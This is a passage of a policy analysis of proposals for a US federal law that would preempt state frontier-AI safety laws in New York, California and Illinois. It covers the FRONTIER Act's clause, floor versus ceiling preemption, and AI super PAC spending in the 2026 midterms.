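Most opponents don't deny that a good federal law would be better than three state ones, but they fear that Congress will replace the state laws with something weaker or unenforced. Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, all attacked the June draft's preemption clause. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Representative Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

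A mistake in a federal law would also be harder to correct. New York rewrote its law within months of passing it, and Illinois then required audits, which neither California nor New York had done. Changing a federal law usually takes 60 Senate votes and the president's signature. This is a strong argument for letting states act first in such a fast-changing field, though the argument weakens as states learn what works.

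### Would one safety framework satisfy three states?

The usual complaint about a "patchwork" of inconsistent state rules was fairer for frontier safety in 2025 than it is now. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* says that the New York and California bills differed enough in scope, structure and enforcement to worry developers that operate nationally. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). IAPP calls this a "remarkably rapid" case of other states following California. Illinois's law, signed on 6 July, is also modelled largely on California's, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains.

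A large developer could comply with all three by following the strictest version of each duty:

| Duty | How the states differ | What would satisfy all three |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Very little | One document |
| Incident reports | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | One report within 72 hours, sent to three agencies |
| Outside audit | Illinois only | One audit a year |
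| Ownership filing and fee | New York and Illinois | Two filings and two payments |
| Anonymous reporting by employees | California and Illinois | One internal channel |

JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* predicts that companies will do roughly this for incidents, by designing their procedures around New York's deadline. A company's lawyers would still have to compare the exact wording of the laws, and all three states could fine the company for the same mistake. But the maximum combined fine for a first violation in all three would be $3 million, or 0.6 percent of revenue for the smallest company that could face it.

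None of these differences forces a developer to break one state's law to obey another's. That would happen if, for example, one state required developers to publish test results that another required them to keep secret. Today's frontier laws therefore provide weak support for the patchwork claim, and even weaker support where startups are concerned, since the laws exempt nearly all of them.

The claim is stronger as a forecast. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists further frontier bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, though it presents them as signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. Each new state may copy the others and add one duty of its own, as Illinois did with audits. Officials and judges in different states can also interpret identical wording differently. Illinois seems to accept the case for uniformity within its borders. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that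 the state's law stops cities and counties from regulating AI.

### The laws that startups do face

The patchwork of state laws is much more extensive for companies' use of AI than for frontier development. States have legislated on algorithmic discrimination, workplace surveillance, deepfakes, privacy and consumer protection. A ten-person company that sells hiring software built on someone else's model has no duties under any frontier law, but it may have to check the employment and privacy rules of every state where it has customers.

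These laws also change quickly. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with one based mainly on notices to consumers. The same month, Connecticut passed SB 5, which covers AI in employment, consumer systems and services for young people. CCIA asked the governor to veto it, saying it risked "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it.

Small companies would therefore gain most from a federal law that overrode state rules on how AI is used. Such a law would also remove the most protection from workers and consumers, which helps explain why Congress has moved away from the idea. The main House bill leaves those rules almost untouched. It may be worth passing for other reasons, but it would not let startups escape Colorado's or Connecticut's rules.

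### From a ten-year ban to three subjects

The first major attempt to block state AI laws came in 2025, when Republicans added a ten-year moratorium to a large budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restricted AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Supporters offered to shorten it to five years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

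President Trump then tried to achieve something similar without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which had the Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with AI laws that the administration considered "onerous" would also lose their share of the money in a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme that was for purposes other than building networks.

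An executive order alone can't displace a state law. The Constitution gives that effect to federal statutes and treaties, and courts extend it to regulations that Congress has authorised. The task force therefore has to persuade a judge that a state law breaks an existing federal rule. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this point within days of the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the broadband money.

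The Justice Department got no ruling from its case against Colorado, because the state rewrote its law first. KPMG, the accounting firm, thought it was unclear whether the administration would challenge the three frontier laws. Challenging them would be harder politically, because Trump's accord with the AI companies includes some of the same measures. The order may still have discouraged other states from legislating, though it didn't stop Illinois or Connecticut.

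On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", while CCIA's president welcomed it. That same month, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft that would displace state law only where it conflicted with federal law, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Under her draft, a court would probably let a state law stand if a company could obey both laws, as it usually can when the state law is merely stricter.

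The 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June was narrower than the moratorium. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but would still have let them regulate deployment and use. The line between development and use is not always clear. A chatbot law that dictates what a company tells its customers regulates use, but one that requires the company to retrain its model may regulate development. Trahan's office told Saxena that the draft would reach California's training-data law, AB 2013, and parts of a California law on marking AI-made content. Safety groups were unimpressed. One said the plan did too little against the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

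### The FRONTIER Act's clause

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would narrow the freeze again but make it permanent. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, all limited to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, set rules for their own purchases, and apply general laws that don't target AI developers. AB 2013 would probably survive, because the training data summaries it requires have little to do with catastrophic risk.

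In a statement from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat who supports the bill, praised it for replacing "a fifty-state patchwork". AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, welcomed the "narrower preemption" in a release on Capitol Releases.

The bill doesn't define "new". A court could read it to cover only duties that states create after the federal law passes, which would leave SB 53 in force. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois, so the sponsors meant to cover existing duties too. Congress could avoid years of litigation by naming the laws it wants to displace.

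The clause also bars the mildest state rules but doesn't expressly bar some of the strongest. California could no longer require a developer to publish a safety plan. But a law like SB 1047, which would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, doesn't fall neatly into any of the three areas. A court might still block such a law for interfering with the federal scheme, but the text doesn't say so. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, which matters because the bill has no section on whistleblowers.

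thezvi objects most to the permanence. The bill gives most of the work to a new under secretary of commerce, and if that official isn't interested in enforcement, he argues, nobody can enforce the rules, including the states. This is somewhat overstated. A state attorney general who opts in could sue a developer for breaking the federal rules. But the US attorney general could sue over the same violations, which would pause the state's case or prevent a new one, and a weak federal settlement might then end the matter. The outside assessments for the biggest developers also can't begin until the under secretary licenses somebody to do them. An unwilling administration could therefore leave a good deal of the law unused while its preemption clause stayed in force.

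One remedy would be to make preemption depend on enforcement, for instance by letting state duties return if the federal office missed its deadlines. Alternatively, Congress could restore the three-year limit from the June draft.

### A floor or a ceiling

The July clause sets a federal ceiling in its three areas, which means that no state may require more than the federal rule does. A federal floor is the least that a developer must do everywhere, and states can add to it. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version that would replace the ceiling with "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

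A startup that trained a general-purpose model with 10^24 FLOP, about 1 percent of the federal threshold, would have no duties under the FRONTIER Act. California might later decide that distillation has made such models dangerous and require their developers to report serious incidents.

- Under a ceiling, California couldn't enforce the new rule. The bill's preemption clause protects anyone who builds or trains an AI model, including developers too small to have federal duties, so the startup would have nothing to report to either government.
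- Under a floor, California's rule would survive because it is stricter than the federal rule, which asks nothing of this startup. The company would have to report, and might face a slightly different rule in the next state.

The ceiling is clearly better for this startup, but it would leave a gap if small models became dangerous, and only Congress could close it. This is the best reason for small developers to care about the redraft, even though today's state laws don't apply to them.

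A federal floor also requires someone to decide which law is "more protective". That is easy for incident-reporting deadlines, because 72 hours is stricter than 15 days, but harder if a state demands more detailed audits from fewer companies. Courts would have to compare the laws either duty by duty or as a whole, and the two methods could give different answers. Large companies would gain little certainty, and CCIA may well conclude that a floor would leave the current patchwork of state laws in place.

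Congress could limit state laws differently depending on a developer's size. For the biggest companies, federal law could set a minimum standard, leaving states free to go further where the danger is probably greatest. For developers below the federal thresholds, Congress could bar states from adding requirements, which would give startups the single rule they ask for. Safety advocates would lose the option of regulating small developers through state law, but no state has yet used that option much.

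### At least $117 million on the midterms

Preemption was also one of the main issues dividing two groups of political funds in the 2026 elections. Both used super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose backers include a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light national rules that override state ones. Public First wants stricter regulation. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

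NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report, gives these totals soon after the election:

| Network | Spending | Backed candidates elected to Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled |
| Public First | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Sledge found in late October that the two networks had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. That is hard to reconcile with 41 wins out of 48 unless the two counts cover different races.

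The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York City. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, lost in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. The side that spent less won, so money alone can't explain the result. The victory also led to protests by OpenAI employees, and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million.

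In the final weeks of the campaign, Leading the Future and a closely linked fund spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. She lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Two candidates who had written state AI laws won House seats with help from Public First: Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. Other winners may not act as their backers hoped. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI rules.

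The election results are poor evidence of what voters think about preemption. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, but many were angry about data centres and jobs, and Democrats won almost everywhere. An earlier Annenberg survey is more useful for predicting votes in Congress. It found that 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

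### Bargaining in the new Congress

The elections strengthened the opponents of preemption. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so Trahan depends less on a ceiling to win Republican support in the House. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats also gained full control of six more state governments and now hold 30 governorships. With those gains, states may well pass more AI laws while Congress argues.

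With 56 senators, Democrats would still need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Leading the Future's spokesman made the same point after the election when he told advocates to build "a broad coalition". Overriding a veto would take many more Republicans in both chambers. Writing for Cato in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) hopes that the threat of a veto will produce a light-touch law.

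Preemption is the main thing safety advocates can offer in return for Republican votes. If a bill imposes strong duties but still lets states go further, industry has little reason to lobby for it, and Trump, who wanted a minimally burdensome standard, has good reason to veto it. Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's changes by 1 December. But companies also have more to lose from a stalemate than they did a year ago. If Congress passes nothing, New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and companies that wanted one national rule will face three state laws, probably with more to follow. That should make them more willing to accept serious federal duties in exchange for preemption, perhaps with an expiry date.
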